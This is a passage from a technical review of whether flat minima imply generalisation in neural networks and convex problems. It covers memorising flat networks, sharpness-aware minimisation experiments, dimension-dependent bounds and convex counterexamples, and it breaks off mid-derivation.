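Walter and colleagues tracked relative sharpness while attacking images in ten small steps, each of which increased the loss. Sharpness peaked near the point where the predicted class changed, since the network is most uncertain there, then dropped almost to zero while the loss remained high. They call this flat region of confident error the "uncanny valley". Although the curvature there is close to zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights stays large, because the network gives the correct class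 almost no probability. They report results mainly for a residual network on CIFAR-10, and found the same rise and fall in sharpness with three other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

An attacker chose these images, so the result does not measure how well the network generalises to new data. But it does show that low curvature at an input is not a sign that the prediction there is correct.

Flatness still has a local benefit. Walter and colleagues prove that low relative sharpness at an input limits how much the loss can rise when the input changes slightly. To test this, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. They applied a weak attack, under which the original network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly. With larger factors, the loss stayed nearly constant over more of the attack's path before rising sharply.

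This scaling changes no classification, so the network scaled by a factor of 50 misclassifies the same altered images as the original, but its loss on the images it gets clearly wrong is about 50 times higher.

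## Networks with bias terms: the flattest solution can memorise

A flat network can also memorise its labels without growing more confident. Under squared loss, an exact fit fixes every output at its label, and the loss has the same curvature at every output value. Even so, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) constructed a memorising network that is as flat as any exact fit can be. Their network has many inputs, and the result depends on whether its hidden units have biases.

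In the task, each input x is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of the first two, y = x₁x₂, so it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant. The labels contain no noise, so a network that has learned the rule makes no mistakes.

This network extends the earlier one to d inputs and drops the output bias. Hidden unit j computes max(0, uⱼ·x + bⱼ), where uⱼ is a vector of d weights, and its outgoing weight is vⱼ. Wen and colleagues compare this network with one that has no biases bⱼ. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, so the "flattest" fits in this section are the exact fits with the smallest trace. They omit the factor of ½ from the squared loss, which doubles every curvature. At an exact fit, the trace is (2/n) Σ|gᵢ|², where gᵢ is again the gradient of the output at training point i.

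### Without biases, the flattest fits generalise

A hidden unit without a bias is active on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Since x and −x are equally likely, the unit is active on about half the data, whatever its weights. If n is large enough compared with d, every possible unit is active on a sizeable share of the training points. Each unit then adds |uⱼ|² + d·vⱼ² to the trace, up to constant factors, which is at least 2√d·|uⱼ||vⱼ|. The trace therefore limits the sum of the |uⱼ||vⱼ|, called the path norm. Rescaling the layers leaves the path norm unchanged, and a small path norm limits how complicated the network's function can be.

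Four units without biases are enough to solve the task:

f(x) = ½|x₁ + x₂| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, which Wen and colleagues tilt slightly to keep their kinks off the training points. The path norm of this network is 2√2 for every d, so the path norm of the flattest fits is also bounded by a constant. So if n is at least of order d log d, then with high probability every flattest fit has an expected squared error of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The same proof covers fits whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum, with a larger constant in the bound.

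*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) had already proved a similar result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. For every exact fit at which stochastic gradient descent with batches of one example can settle, the theorem bounds the error by order 1/(η²n), where η is the step size.

The condition on n is essential to the argument. If there are at most d training points and they are linearly independent, we can choose u so that u·x is positive at one of them and negative at all the others. Even a unit without a bias can then respond to only one training point.

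### One hidden unit for each training point

With biases, a unit can single out one point however many training points there are. For the training input xᵢ, take the unit

max(0, xᵢ·x − (d − 1))

The product xᵢ·x is the number of positions where the two lists agree minus the number where they differ. It equals d when x = xᵢ and is at most d − 2 for any other list. The unit therefore outputs 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other possible input. For example, with d = 3 and xᵢ = (1, 1, −1), the unit is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2), which is positive at only one of the eight possible inputs.

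A network that gives each training point its own unit, with the label as the outgoing weight, fits every label and outputs 0 everywhere else. Wen and colleagues count an output of 0 as a mistake, so the error rate is 1 − n/2^d. With d = 30 there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and 100 training points leave an error rate of 99.99999%. Counting every 0 as a mistake is a little harsh, because guessing at random on those inputs would get half of them right. The expected squared error is almost exactly 1, the same as for a network that always outputs 0.

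The construction works whenever the training inputs are extreme points, meaning that for each one, some hyperplane separates it from the rest. Corners of a cube and points on a sphere qualify. On a line, only the two end points do, which fits the earlier result that a flat network with one-dimensional input can memorise labels at the ends of the data but not in the middle.

### Why no exact fit is flatter

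Consider any exact fit and one training point x with label y. Let hⱼ be the value of hidden unit j there, and include only the active units. The derivative of the output is hⱼ with respect to vⱼ, vⱼx with respect to uⱼ, and vⱼ with respect to bⱼ. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

|g|² = Σ [hⱼ² + vⱼ²(|x|² + 1)] ≥ 2√(|x|² + 1) · Σ|vⱼhⱼ| ≥ 2√(|x|² + 1) · |y|

The first inequality is again that of arithmetic and geometric means. The second holds because the vⱼhⱼ add up to the output, which equals y. Averaging over the training points gives

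trace ≥ (4/n) Σ |yᵢ|√(|xᵢ|² + 1)

The square root is the length of the input with a 1 appended for the bias. In the ±1 task this length is always √(d + 1), so the trace is at least 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30.

Only one unit of the memorising network is active at each training point. Multiplying that unit's incoming weights and bias by r and dividing its outgoing weight by r gives h = r and |v| = 1/r. Both inequalities become equalities when r² = √(d + 1), or r ≈ 2.36 for d = 30. The memorising network then has the smallest trace possible for an exact fit. The bound covers all choices of weights, so rescaling the layers of another network that fits the data exactly cannot give a smaller trace.

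The minimum trace depends on the labels only through their absolute values, so it can't be used to tell whether there was anything to learn. It is the same for a hundred coin-flip labels as for a hundred labels that follow the rule, and it does not grow with more data. In the one-input network, by contrast, the sharpness needed to fit noisy labels grew like n².

Wen and colleagues extend the construction to networks of any depth with biases in the first layer. With three layers of weights and d = 30, the minimum sharpness is about 18.8, and a memorising network again reaches it.

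### A tie with a network that solves the task

Some of the flattest fits do generalise. Take one unit for each of the four sign patterns (s, t) of the first two inputs:

f(x) = Σ s·t·max(0, s·x₁ + t·x₂ − 1)

For any input, only the unit with the matching pattern is active. Its value is 1, and its outgoing weight is the correct label. Scaling the weights by the same r as before gives h = r and |v| = 1/r at every training point, so the trace is again 4√(d + 1). (The paper gives r = (d² + 1)^(1/4), but the squared length of a ±1 vector is d, so the right value is (d + 1)^(1/4).) This network is correct on all 1.07 billion inputs and has the same trace as the network that memorises only 100 of them.

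The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the usual measure of sharpness, favours memorisation. In the memorising network, each training point uses its own parameters, so the gᵢ are orthogonal to one another and the Hessian has n equal non-zero eigenvalues. For d = 30 and n = 100, each is about 0.22. No exact fit can have a lower maximum, because its Hessian has at most n non-zero eigenvalues and they add up to at least 22.3.

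In the four-unit network, at least a quarter of the training points share a unit, and their gradients have a large common part. This raises the largest eigenvalue to at least 3 with balanced weights, and to at least 1.7 under any rescaling of the units. Gradient descent can settle on the memorising network at step sizes up to about 9, but on the balanced four-unit network only at step sizes below about 0.66. Lowering a ceiling on sharpness would therefore exclude the four-unit network well before the memorising one.

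For the same pair of networks, *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* proves that the memorising network has the larger parameter norm at equal r and with enough training points. With d = 30 and the balanced r, the squared parameters of a single memorising unit add up to about 4,850, compared with about 68 for the whole four-unit network. Most of that comes from the bias of −(d − 1)r, which the unit needs in order to output zero at every other possible input. The weights can be much smaller if it only has to output zero at the other training points. Still, the difference in norm means that weight decay favours the four-unit network, even though flatness does not.

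### The lowest possible curvature is still not zero

Qiao and Wang's memorising network under logistic loss can meet any limit on sharpness. The memorising network here can't have a trace below 22.3 when d = 30, so it is flat only compared with other exact fits. That is still enough to defeat a guarantee, because a rule that accepts only exact fits with a trace below 22.3 would accept none, and a rule with any higher limit would accept the memorising network.

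Wen and colleagues connect the two cases in an appendix on label smoothing, a common change to the logistic loss that discourages extreme confidence. It trains the network to give the recorded label a probability of 1 − p instead of 1. The best output then has the same sign as the label and a finite size of log((1 − p)/p), which is about 1.39 for p = 0.2.

At that output, the loss has a second derivative of p(1 − p), whichever label the point has. The trace of a network that fits all the smoothed labels is therefore p(1 − p) times the average of |gᵢ|². Apart from a constant factor, this is the trace for squared loss with the same outputs as targets, so the flattest solutions are the same. (The appendix prints the factor as 1/(p(1 − p)), a slip that does not affect the ranking.)

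The minimum trace under label smoothing is

2p(1 − p) · log((1 − p)/p) · √(d + 1)

For d = 30, the minimum sharpness is about 2.5 at p = 0.2, 0.5 at p = 0.01 and 0.08 at p = 0.001. It goes to zero as p does, which brings back the arbitrarily flat solutions of ordinary logistic loss. Any fixed amount of smoothing keeps the minimum above zero, but a memorising network still reaches it.

This limits what one can conclude from Qiao and Wang's guarantee for uncertain predictions, which they proved for networks with a single input. With p = 0.2, a network with many inputs and bias terms can memorise the training data and be as flat as any other optimal fit, even though its confidence in every training prediction is only 80%.

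### Do continuous inputs avoid the problem?

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, attribute the counterexample to its unusual inputs of +1 and −1. They study networks without biases on Gaussian inputs, with as many training points as dimensions. They conclude that the flattest fits generalise if the noise is low and the network can represent the true function closely enough. They add that the result extends to networks with biases.

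Their explanation does not hold for ReLU networks with biases. Any d points in general position in d dimensions are extreme points, so the one-unit-per-point construction also applies to Gaussian inputs. Their extension to biases also assumes that the activation function is not zero on a whole side of its threshold, which excludes ReLU.

Even the paper's result for networks without biases is doubtful when n = d, because a unit without a bias can then respond to one training point and no others. A network of such units has a trace of (4/n) Σ|yᵢ||xᵢ|, and by the argument of the previous subsections, no exact fit without biases can have a smaller one. The paper's conclusion therefore seems to hold only if the incoming weights are chosen independently of the training data, which is not the case in a trained network.

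Wen and colleagues also tried continuous inputs, drawn uniformly at random from a ball in ten dimensions, with the label |x₁| − |x₂|. They trained on 100 points using SAM, and the network without biases again did much better on new data than the one with biases.

### Which solutions SAM reaches

To see whether training finds the flat memorising network, Wen and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden units on 100 examples of the ±1 task with d = 30. They used SAM, which computes its gradient a short distance ρ uphill from the current parameters. They used batches of one example because they had proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) that SAM reduces the trace with batches of that size, and the largest eigenvalue when the batch is the whole training set. For comparison, they ran full-batch gradient descent with weight decay.

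Without biases, both methods reached perfect accuracy on new data. Weight decay also lowered the trace, as expected, since the trace is closely related to the size of the weights in that network.

With biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than weight decay but did far worse on new data. After about 4,000 passes over the training set, further training with SAM even made performance worse. The same pattern appeared with three layers, with softplus (a smooth substitute for ReLU), and under logistic loss with p = 0.2. SAM came close to the minimum trace in every experiment where Wen and colleagues knew it exactly, so a failure to minimise the trace does not explain the poor generalisation.

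They then added simplified normalisation layers to the network with biases. Simplified batch normalisation divides each hidden unit's value by its root mean square over the training set. Simplified layer normalisation divides the vector of hidden values for each input by its length.

| Network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Did the solution found by SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
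| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for a suitably complete training set | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

With batch normalisation, solutions that memorise are sharper than solutions whose units each cover many points. With 100 training points, a unit that is active on only one of them has a normalised value of 10 there, while a unit with a constant value on a quarter of them has a normalised value of 2. Each memorising unit can therefore have smaller weights, but memorising takes 100 units instead of four, and their lowest possible combined trace is five times as high.

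The theorem for batch normalisation covers fits whose trace is close to the minimum, because the trace reaches its minimum only in the limit of infinite weights. It also requires every combination of the irrelevant inputs in the training set to appear with all four combinations of the relevant ones. The experiments did not meet this requirement, but SAM still learned the rule. In the trained first layer, the weights on each of the two relevant inputs had a total length of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

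### What the layer-normalisation result says about SAM

With layer normalisation, minimising the trace barely favours one exact fit over another. Apart from a safeguard for very small values, the normalised hidden values always form a vector of length 1, so they always contribute 2 to the trace. The rest comes from the first layer and, as with batch normalisation, shrinks towards zero as that layer's weights and biases are scaled up. Any exact fit can therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum of 2, and both a memorising network and a four-unit network reach it exactly.

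SAM nevertheless found networks that generalised almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues repeated the run with the norm of the first layer's weights and biases held at 10, so that SAM could not reduce the trace by enlarging them, and got the same result. They conclude that SAM relies on some further, unidentified mechanism. That conclusion assumes SAM caused the generalisation, but they report no run with layer normalisation and without SAM. Ordinary gradient descent might also have learned the rule in that setting, in which case the architecture would explain the success.

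Evidence from larger networks also suggests that low sharpness is not the whole reason SAM helps. In *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) applied SAM's uphill move only to the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, which typically make up about 0.1% of all parameters. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and measured its sharpness, correcting for rescaling and confidence.

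Plain stochastic gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 80.7% with a sharpness of 0.071. Ordinary SAM reached 83.1% with a lower sharpness of 0.048. The restricted version had the highest accuracy, 84.2%, but also the highest sharpness, 0.090. Moving an equally small random selection of parameters gave only 81.0%, so the benefit came from the choice of parameters, not just from moving fewer of them.

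Flatter minima also do not always give higher test accuracy. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) reports that, with small batches, increasing SAM's distance ρ lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. With large batches, the eigenvalue kept falling, but accuracy stopped improving and sometimes dropped. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can end at a minimum that is not flat in convex problems built as worst cases.

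The order in which SAM learns features is one candidate for the missing mechanism. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies linear models whose coefficients are products of trained weights, under logistic loss. With two weights per coefficient, the model relied at first on the less important inputs and shifted towards the more important ones with longer training or larger initial weights. SAM's solution in that model therefore depends on the initial weights and on when training stops, neither of which can be inferred from the final curvature.

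## Many inputs: flatness helps, but at a rate that collapses with dimension

Wen and colleagues' memorising network works only if a hyperplane can separate each training input from all the others. When enough inputs fill a solid ball, most have neighbours on every side, and any hidden unit that responds to one of these also responds to others. Liang and colleagues studied this case for two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained with squared loss. They proved that the generalisation gap of every flat network shrinks to zero as the data set grows, but that the amount of data required rises exponentially with the input dimension, d.

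### A limit that fades towards the surface

The inputs come from a uniform distribution over a ball of radius 1. A hidden unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v is active on one side of a hyperplane, where the slope of the function changes by |u||v|. Call this the unit's strength, and let t be the distance of the hyperplane from the centre of the ball. Every stable solution for step size η satisfies

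Σ |uⱼ||vⱼ| w(tⱼ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + 2√(2L)

where L is the training loss. This is the one-input inequality with hyperplanes in place of knots. Nacson and colleagues had derived a version of it in 2023 for networks that fit the data exactly.

As before, the weight w(t) is roughly the square of the share of points beyond the hyperplane, multiplied by their mean distance from it. Near the surface, the share shrinks like (1 − t)^((d+1)/2) and the mean distance like 1 − t, so w(t) is about (1 − t)^(d+2).

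As the number of inputs d grows, a unit with a fixed threshold t is active on less of the data. At t = 0.5, its share falls from 25% when d = 1 to about 4% when d = 10. At t = 0.8, it falls from 10% to about 0.05%. A unit that is zero up to t = 0.9 and rises to 1 at the surface needs a strength of 10. Up to constant factors, it adds 0.01 to the sum when d = 1 but only 10⁻¹¹ when d = 10, so a limit on the sum barely restricts such a unit in ten dimensions.

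### The upper bound

To bound the generalisation gap, Liang and colleagues divide the ball into a thin outer shell of thickness ε and an inner ball. Thresholds that cross the inner ball have a weight of at least about ε^(d+2), so the limit on the weighted sum also limits the ordinary path norm there, though the limit on the path norm is looser by a factor of ε^(−(d+2)). Known results for networks with a small path norm then bound the gap in the inner ball. In the shell, the proof assumes only that the network's outputs are bounded, so the error there is at most proportional to the share of the data in the shell.

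As d grows, the shell left out of the bound contains a larger share of the data. The outer tenth of the radius contains 10% of the data when d = 1, 41% when d = 5 and 88% when d = 20. A thinner shell leaves out less data but loosens the bound on the inner ball.

The best compromise gives a gap of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), the rate in the paper's theorem. The paper's summary of results gives a slightly slower rate, n^(−1/(2d+4)), which is the safer figure. The weight depends on the training points and can differ from its ideal value by about n^(−1/2), so the argument breaks down if the shell is so thin that the weight falls below that level. The theorem assumes only that the labels and outputs are bounded, so it applies even when the labels are pure noise.

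### Disjoint caps and empty space

A better proof could improve the upper bound, but only to a limited extent, because Liang and colleagues also constructed flat networks whose errors no method can detect from the training data.

A hyperplane near the surface slices a cap off the ball. A cap of height h is about √h wide, so the surface has room for about h^(−(d−1)/2) caps that do not overlap. Each cap contains a fraction of about h^((d+1)/2) of the ball's volume. A network can have one hidden unit for each cap, which outputs zero outside the cap and rises to either 1 or −1 at the surface.

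Now choose h so that each cap contains one training point on average, which makes h about n^(−2/(d+1)). By chance, about 37% of the caps contain no points at all. Take two networks that agree on the occupied caps and have opposite signs on the empty ones. Their outputs are identical at every training point. If one of them generated the labels, the other has a training loss of zero, and no method can tell from the data which is the true function. The empty caps together make up a share of about h of the ball, and the networks differ by up to 2 there. The wrong network therefore has a population risk of order

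n^(−2/(d+1))

The proof assumes a step size small enough for these networks to be stable, which is a mild assumption. With balanced weights, the squared gradient with respect to a unit's own parameters is at most 2√2 at any point in its cap, however thin the cap is. The sharpness is therefore at most 1 + 2√2·m/n, where m is the largest number of training points in any cap and the 1 comes from the output bias. Any exact fit with an output bias has a sharpness of at least 1, so these networks are almost as flat as an exact fit can be. Gradient descent could settle on them at step sizes up to nearly 2.

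With one input, the ball is a line segment with two ends, so there is room for only two caps. The construction instead places about 1/ε narrow bumps within a distance ε of one end, each of height 1 and width ε². Their total weighted roughness stays bounded because the weight there is below ε³. If ε is about n^(−1/2), each bump contains about one training point on average, and many contain none. The squared error over the whole range can therefore shrink no faster than n^(−1/2) in the worst case, compared with n^(−4/5) on an interior interval. Liang and colleagues give an upper bound of n^(−4/11) for one input, although the allowance for sampling error in the weight would slow this to n^(−1/6).

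### Ten thousand examples

The table shows these rates for n = 10,000. It omits constants that depend on d, so the figures show how the bounds scale, not the actual size of the error.

| Inputs | Upper bound, n^(−1/(2d+4)) | Lower bound, n^(−2/(d+1)), or n^(−1/2) for one input | Increase in data that halves the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 4 times |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.046 | 8 times |
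| 20 | 0.81 | 0.42 | about 1,450 times |

For networks whose path norm stays below a fixed limit, the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for any number of inputs. This rate is 0.1 at n = 10,000, and halving it takes 16 times as much data. The exact exponent is (d+3)/(4d+6), which is 2/5 when d = 1, as in the earlier small-parameter theorem, and falls towards 1/4 as d grows. Weight decay directly keeps the path norm small, and it penalises a unit near the surface as much as any other unit of the same strength.

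Liang and colleagues call the difference between flat and small-norm solutions an exponential separation, but it appears only in higher dimensions. These rates prove that a small norm gives the better guarantee from eight inputs upward, but not with five, where the lower bound for flat networks is smaller than 0.1. With 20 inputs, the lower bound for flat networks falls to 0.1 only after about 30 billion examples, whereas the small-norm rate reaches 0.1 with ten thousand.

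For data spread evenly through a ball, flatness therefore implies generalisation as n grows without bound and d stays fixed. But with 20 inputs and a realistic number of examples, flatness gives almost no assurance that any particular network will generalise. The lower bound concerns the worst flat network, however, and training might avoid such networks.

The same paper also bounds the squared distance between the network and a true function f₀ when the labels contain Gaussian noise. The theorem requires the network's error to be no larger than that of f₀ at every training point. This condition is stricter than the paper suggests when it calls it mild. The error of f₀ at a point is the noise there, so the network may deviate from f₀ only in the direction of the noise. A network that had learned f₀ almost perfectly would typically violate the condition at about half the points. However, the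 proof needs the condition to hold only on average, over the whole data set and over the inner ball, much like the condition in the one-input theorem.

### Shattering in trained networks

Gradient descent does find networks that resemble the cap construction. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues took 512 points in ten dimensions and labelled them with a linear function plus noise of variance 1. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units at a step size of η = 0.9 without weight decay. The sharpness stayed near the limit of 2/η ≈ 2.2, so the network was flat. Each unit was active on at most 10% of the data, yet its weights remained large. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering" because the units' thresholds break the data into small pieces.

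The flat network ended with a mean squared error of 1.105. A second network, trained with weight decay and a step size of 0.01, ended at 0.055, and all its units remained active. The paper calls these figures training errors in its text and mean squared errors in a figure caption. They only make sense as errors measured against the true function, without the noise. If they were measured against the noisy labels, 1.105 would be close to the true function's own error, and 0.055 would mean that the network with weight decay had memorised nearly all the noise, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Measured against the true function, a network that reproduces every noisy label has an error of about 1, the variance of the noise.

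A model that always outputs 0 has an error of only about 0.083, because the linear function is small over most of the ball. The flat network did 13 times worse, and the one with weight decay did only modestly better. Ordinary linear regression would have an expected error of about 0.021.

The comparison changes both the step size and the weight decay, so it does not isolate the effect of either. It does show that a low upper limit on sharpness did not stop a network from fitting noise, even though the true function was a plane.

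A second set of experiments measured how quickly the error falls with more data, using 32 to 512 points, one to five inputs and five runs for each setting. On a plot of log error against log n, the slope for plain gradient descent flattened quickly as inputs were added, to about 0.1 at d = 5. At that slope, 16 times as much data reduces the error by only about 24%. With weight decay, the slopes were above 0.5 for every d, so the same increase in data reduces the error by at least 75%. The slope of 0.1 lies between 0.07 and 0.33, the exponents of the two theoretical bounds for five inputs. Five data set sizes are few for estimating a rate, but the contrast with weight decay is large.

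In further runs with 512 points, a step size of 0.5 and one input, every unit's threshold ended up outside the data, so the network was a straight line. With six inputs, up to 65% of the units had thresholds inside the data. As the number of inputs rose, the training loss fell but the error relative to the true function grew.

Larger steps did not solve the problem. With five inputs, they left more units active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the units that remained active grew.

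### Which data are easy to shatter

In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis from inputs distributed uniformly in a ball to other arrangements, again for two-layer ReLU networks and squared loss. They use "data shatterability" to mean how easily hidden units can divide the data into many small, separate regions.

The main tool is half-space depth. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it. Depth is ½ at the centre of a symmetric cloud and close to zero at the edge. If a unit's threshold passes through a point of depth T, the unit is active on at least a share T of the data, so flatness limits the unit's strength. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap combines the share of the data with depth below T and, for the deeper region, an error that shrinks as n grows.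 The argument with the shell and the inner ball is a special case.

Liang and colleagues vary the geometry using a family of round distributions with a parameter α, in which a share ε^α of the data lies within ε of the surface. A small α puts most of the data near the surface, and α = 1 gives the same rates as the uniform ball. The table applies their bounds to five inputs and n = 10,000, again leaving out constants.

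| α | Share of data in the outer tenth of the radius | Upper bound on the gap | Lower bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.27 | 0.0014 |

The lower bound, n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)), comes from the same caps as before. Its theorem covers networks with a limited weighted sum of strengths, which is a weaker condition than flatness. But the earlier sharpness calculation applies to these caps too, so the networks that use them are also flat. The bounds are far apart for large α, partly because the upper bound uses a single cut-off depth and does not account for any restraint on units beyond it. In experiments with these four values of α, the error fell faster with n when α was larger.

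As α approaches zero, all the data move to the surface of the ball. Every hyperplane that touches the sphere at a point has no data on its far side, so all depths are zero. One unit per training point can then fit any labels with a sharpness of at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

where D is the largest label in absolute value. For 2,000 points with labels of ±1, this is 1.0015. More data makes the memorising network flatter, so on a sphere flatness gives no guarantee for any n. If the hidden units have no biases and the data are uniform on the sphere, the gap shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/4), similar to the result by Wu and Su.

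### Data with few effective dimensions

Real data rarely fill all the dimensions available to them. Liang and colleagues model this with inputs that lie in J flat pieces, each an m-dimensional ball inside the d-dimensional space. Within one piece, only the part of a unit's incoming weights that lies along that piece affects its output. A unit with 500 inputs therefore behaves on a line like a unit with one input, and its threshold becomes a single knot. The gap is at most of order

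J^(4/m) · n^(−1/(2m+4)) + J · n^(−1/2)

The exponents of n now depend on m instead of d. But the factor J^(4/m) can be enormous. For 20 lines it is 160,000, so the bound gives no useful limit for any realistic data set, and constants that depend on d may make the bound even larger. The theorem explains why the error might shrink at the same rate in spaces of very different dimension, but it doesn't explain why the error should be small.

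The experiments support the claim about rates. With data on 20 lines, the slope of the error against n was almost the same in spaces of 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions.

In the clearest comparison, one network was trained on 2,000 points spread over a sphere in 50 dimensions, and another on 2,000 points lying on 20 lines in the same space. Both networks had 1,024 hidden units, the same starting weights and a step size of 0.4, and their labels came from a quadratic function plus noise of variance 1. In both runs, the sharpness hovered around the limit of 5. On the sphere, the network fitted the noise within 2,000 steps, and its error relative to the true function ended at 1.02. On the lines, the error was 0.07 after 10,000 steps. Most units in the first network were active on less than 10% of the data, while many in the second were active on 10% to 40%. Measuring only the sharpness would not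 have distinguished the network that memorised the noise from the one that mostly avoided fitting it.

Liang and colleagues also compared 30,000 MNIST images with as many random Gaussian inputs of equal dimension. A fixed network labelled both sets, again with noise of variance 1. On the Gaussian inputs, the trained network fitted the noise within a few hundred steps. On MNIST, its error relative to the true function was still well below the noise level after 5,000 steps, although it had begun to rise. The errors were largest for images of low depth, as the theory predicts. The Gaussian vectors were about three times as long as the image vectors, which speeds up training, so geometry may not account for the whole difference in speed.

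## Convex problems: a perfectly flat minimum with poor test performance

In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren show that a perfectly flat minimum can do badly on new data even when the loss is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss may have many minima, but they form a single connected region with no barriers inside it. The failure therefore does not require the complications of neural network losses, such as separate valleys and many settings of the weights that compute the same function. Training methods designed to find flat minima can also end up at such a point, in problems where ordinary gradient descent does well.

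### Zero loss throughout a ball

In stochastic convex optimisation, each example z defines a loss f(w, z) for every parameter vector w, and the training set consists of n independent examples. The losses here are convex, nonnegative and smooth, meaning their curvature never exceeds a constant β. The parameters lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin.

Schliserman and colleagues define a ρ-flat minimum as a point where the loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ. (In the earlier SAM experiments, ρ was the distance that SAM moves uphill. Here that distance is called r.) This definition of flatness is about as strict as possible. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, its trace and the highest loss within ρ are all zero at such a point, so it is perfectly flat by all three measures. Gradient descent could settle there at any step size.

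### A parameter with no effect on the training loss

Their Theorem 1 uses examples that consist of 2ⁿ coin flips, z₁, z₂ and so on, each 0 or 1. The model has one parameter wᵢ for each flip and one extra parameter u. The loss is

f = ½ · max(0, √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + u²) − ρ)²

The loss on an example does not depend on any parameter wᵢ for which zᵢ is 0. If the vector of remaining parameters has length at most ρ, the loss is zero. Otherwise, it is half the square of the excess over ρ. Setting every parameter to zero is ideal because the loss on every possible example is zero at that point and everywhere within ρ of it.

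Any particular flip comes up 0 in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ flips, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) > 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

When n = 3, each example has eight flips. Suppose the training examples are 10110010, 01100110 and 11011010, so that only the eighth flip is 0 in all three. If we set w₈ to 1 and every other parameter to 0, the training loss is zero because it does not depend on w₈. If we then move the parameters by a distance of at most ρ, only the movement in the other parameters affects the loss, and its length is at most ρ. The training loss stays at zero, so the point is a ρ-flat minimum.

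On a new example, the eighth flip equals 1 with probability ½, and the loss is then ½(1 − ρ)². The population risk is therefore (1 − ρ)²/4, or 1/16 at ρ = ½, the largest radius that the theorem covers. This is at least half the population risk of any point in the unit ball, since none exceeds 1/8 at this radius.

The same problem has a sharp minimum that generalises perfectly, at the point where u is ρ and all the other parameters are 0. The loss there is zero on every possible example, but increasing u by δ raises it by δ²/2, the steepest rise from a minimum that a curvature limit of 1 allows.

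| Minimum, with ρ = ½ | Radius within which the training loss stays zero | Population risk |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters 0 | ½ | 0 |
| w₈ = 1, the rest 0 | ½ | 1/16 |
| u = ½, the rest 0 | 0 | 0 |

No minimum is flatter than the bad one. The parameter u affects the loss on every example, so moving it more than ρ from zero raises the training loss, whatever the starting point. The extra parameter u is included so that the bad minimum ties for flattest. Between the origin and the bad minimum, as w₈ rises from 0 to 1, the flatness radius stays at ρ while the population risk rises from 0 to (1 − ρ)²/4.

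The sharp minimum is less impressive than it sounds, because it lies on the surface of the flat ball around the origin, and reducing u slightly would make it flat without changing the loss on any example. The more important half of the theorem is the flat minimum that performs poorly on test data. The training data contain no information about w₈, so the minimum is flat and w₈ can take a harmful value. The empty caps in Liang and colleagues' networks work in much the same way.

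### Six parameters per example are enough

For a hundred training examples, the construction needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ parameters, far more than any real model has. Schliserman and colleagues build on an older construction that needs far fewer, from Feldman's *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2016). It starts from at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors in d dimensions, any two of which have an inner product of at most ½. Each example is a random selection of these vectors, and its loss is the sum of max(0, a·w − 7/8)² over the selected vectors a.

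If n is at most d/6, then with probability above ½ some vector a appears in none of the n examples. Setting w = a gives a training loss of zero, but a new example includes the vector a with probability ½, so the population risk is 1/128.

The bad minimum in Feldman's paper is flat, although the paper is not about flatness. Every vector in the training examples has an inner product of at most ½ with a. Moving w a distance of up to 3/8 from a can raise that inner product to at most 7/8, where the loss is still zero. The minimum is therefore 3/8-flat, in a problem with about six parameters per example.

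The origin generalises perfectly and is flat out to a radius of 7/8, so choosing the flattest minimum might still avoid the bad one. We can remove this difference in flatness by adding a parameter u and the term ½ · max(0, |u| − 3/8)² to every loss. No minimum can then be flat beyond a radius of 3/8, and the bad minimum ties for the flattest. A guarantee based on flatness can therefore fail in a convex problem without an exponential number of parameters.

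### Gradient descent on the worst nearby loss

Identifying the bad minimum in Theorem 1 requires looking for a flip that is 0 throughout the training set, so the theorem gives no reason to expect training to end there. Schliserman and colleagues therefore also analyse sharpness-aware gradient descent (SA-GD). At each step, SA-GD finds the point within a distance r of the current parameters where the training loss is highest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the current parameters.

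SA-GD does what its designers intended. If the step size η is at most 1/(4β), then after T steps the average of all the parameter vectors along the way satisfies

highest training loss within r ≤ |w₁ − w*|²/(ηT) + 4β · max(r − ρ, 0)²

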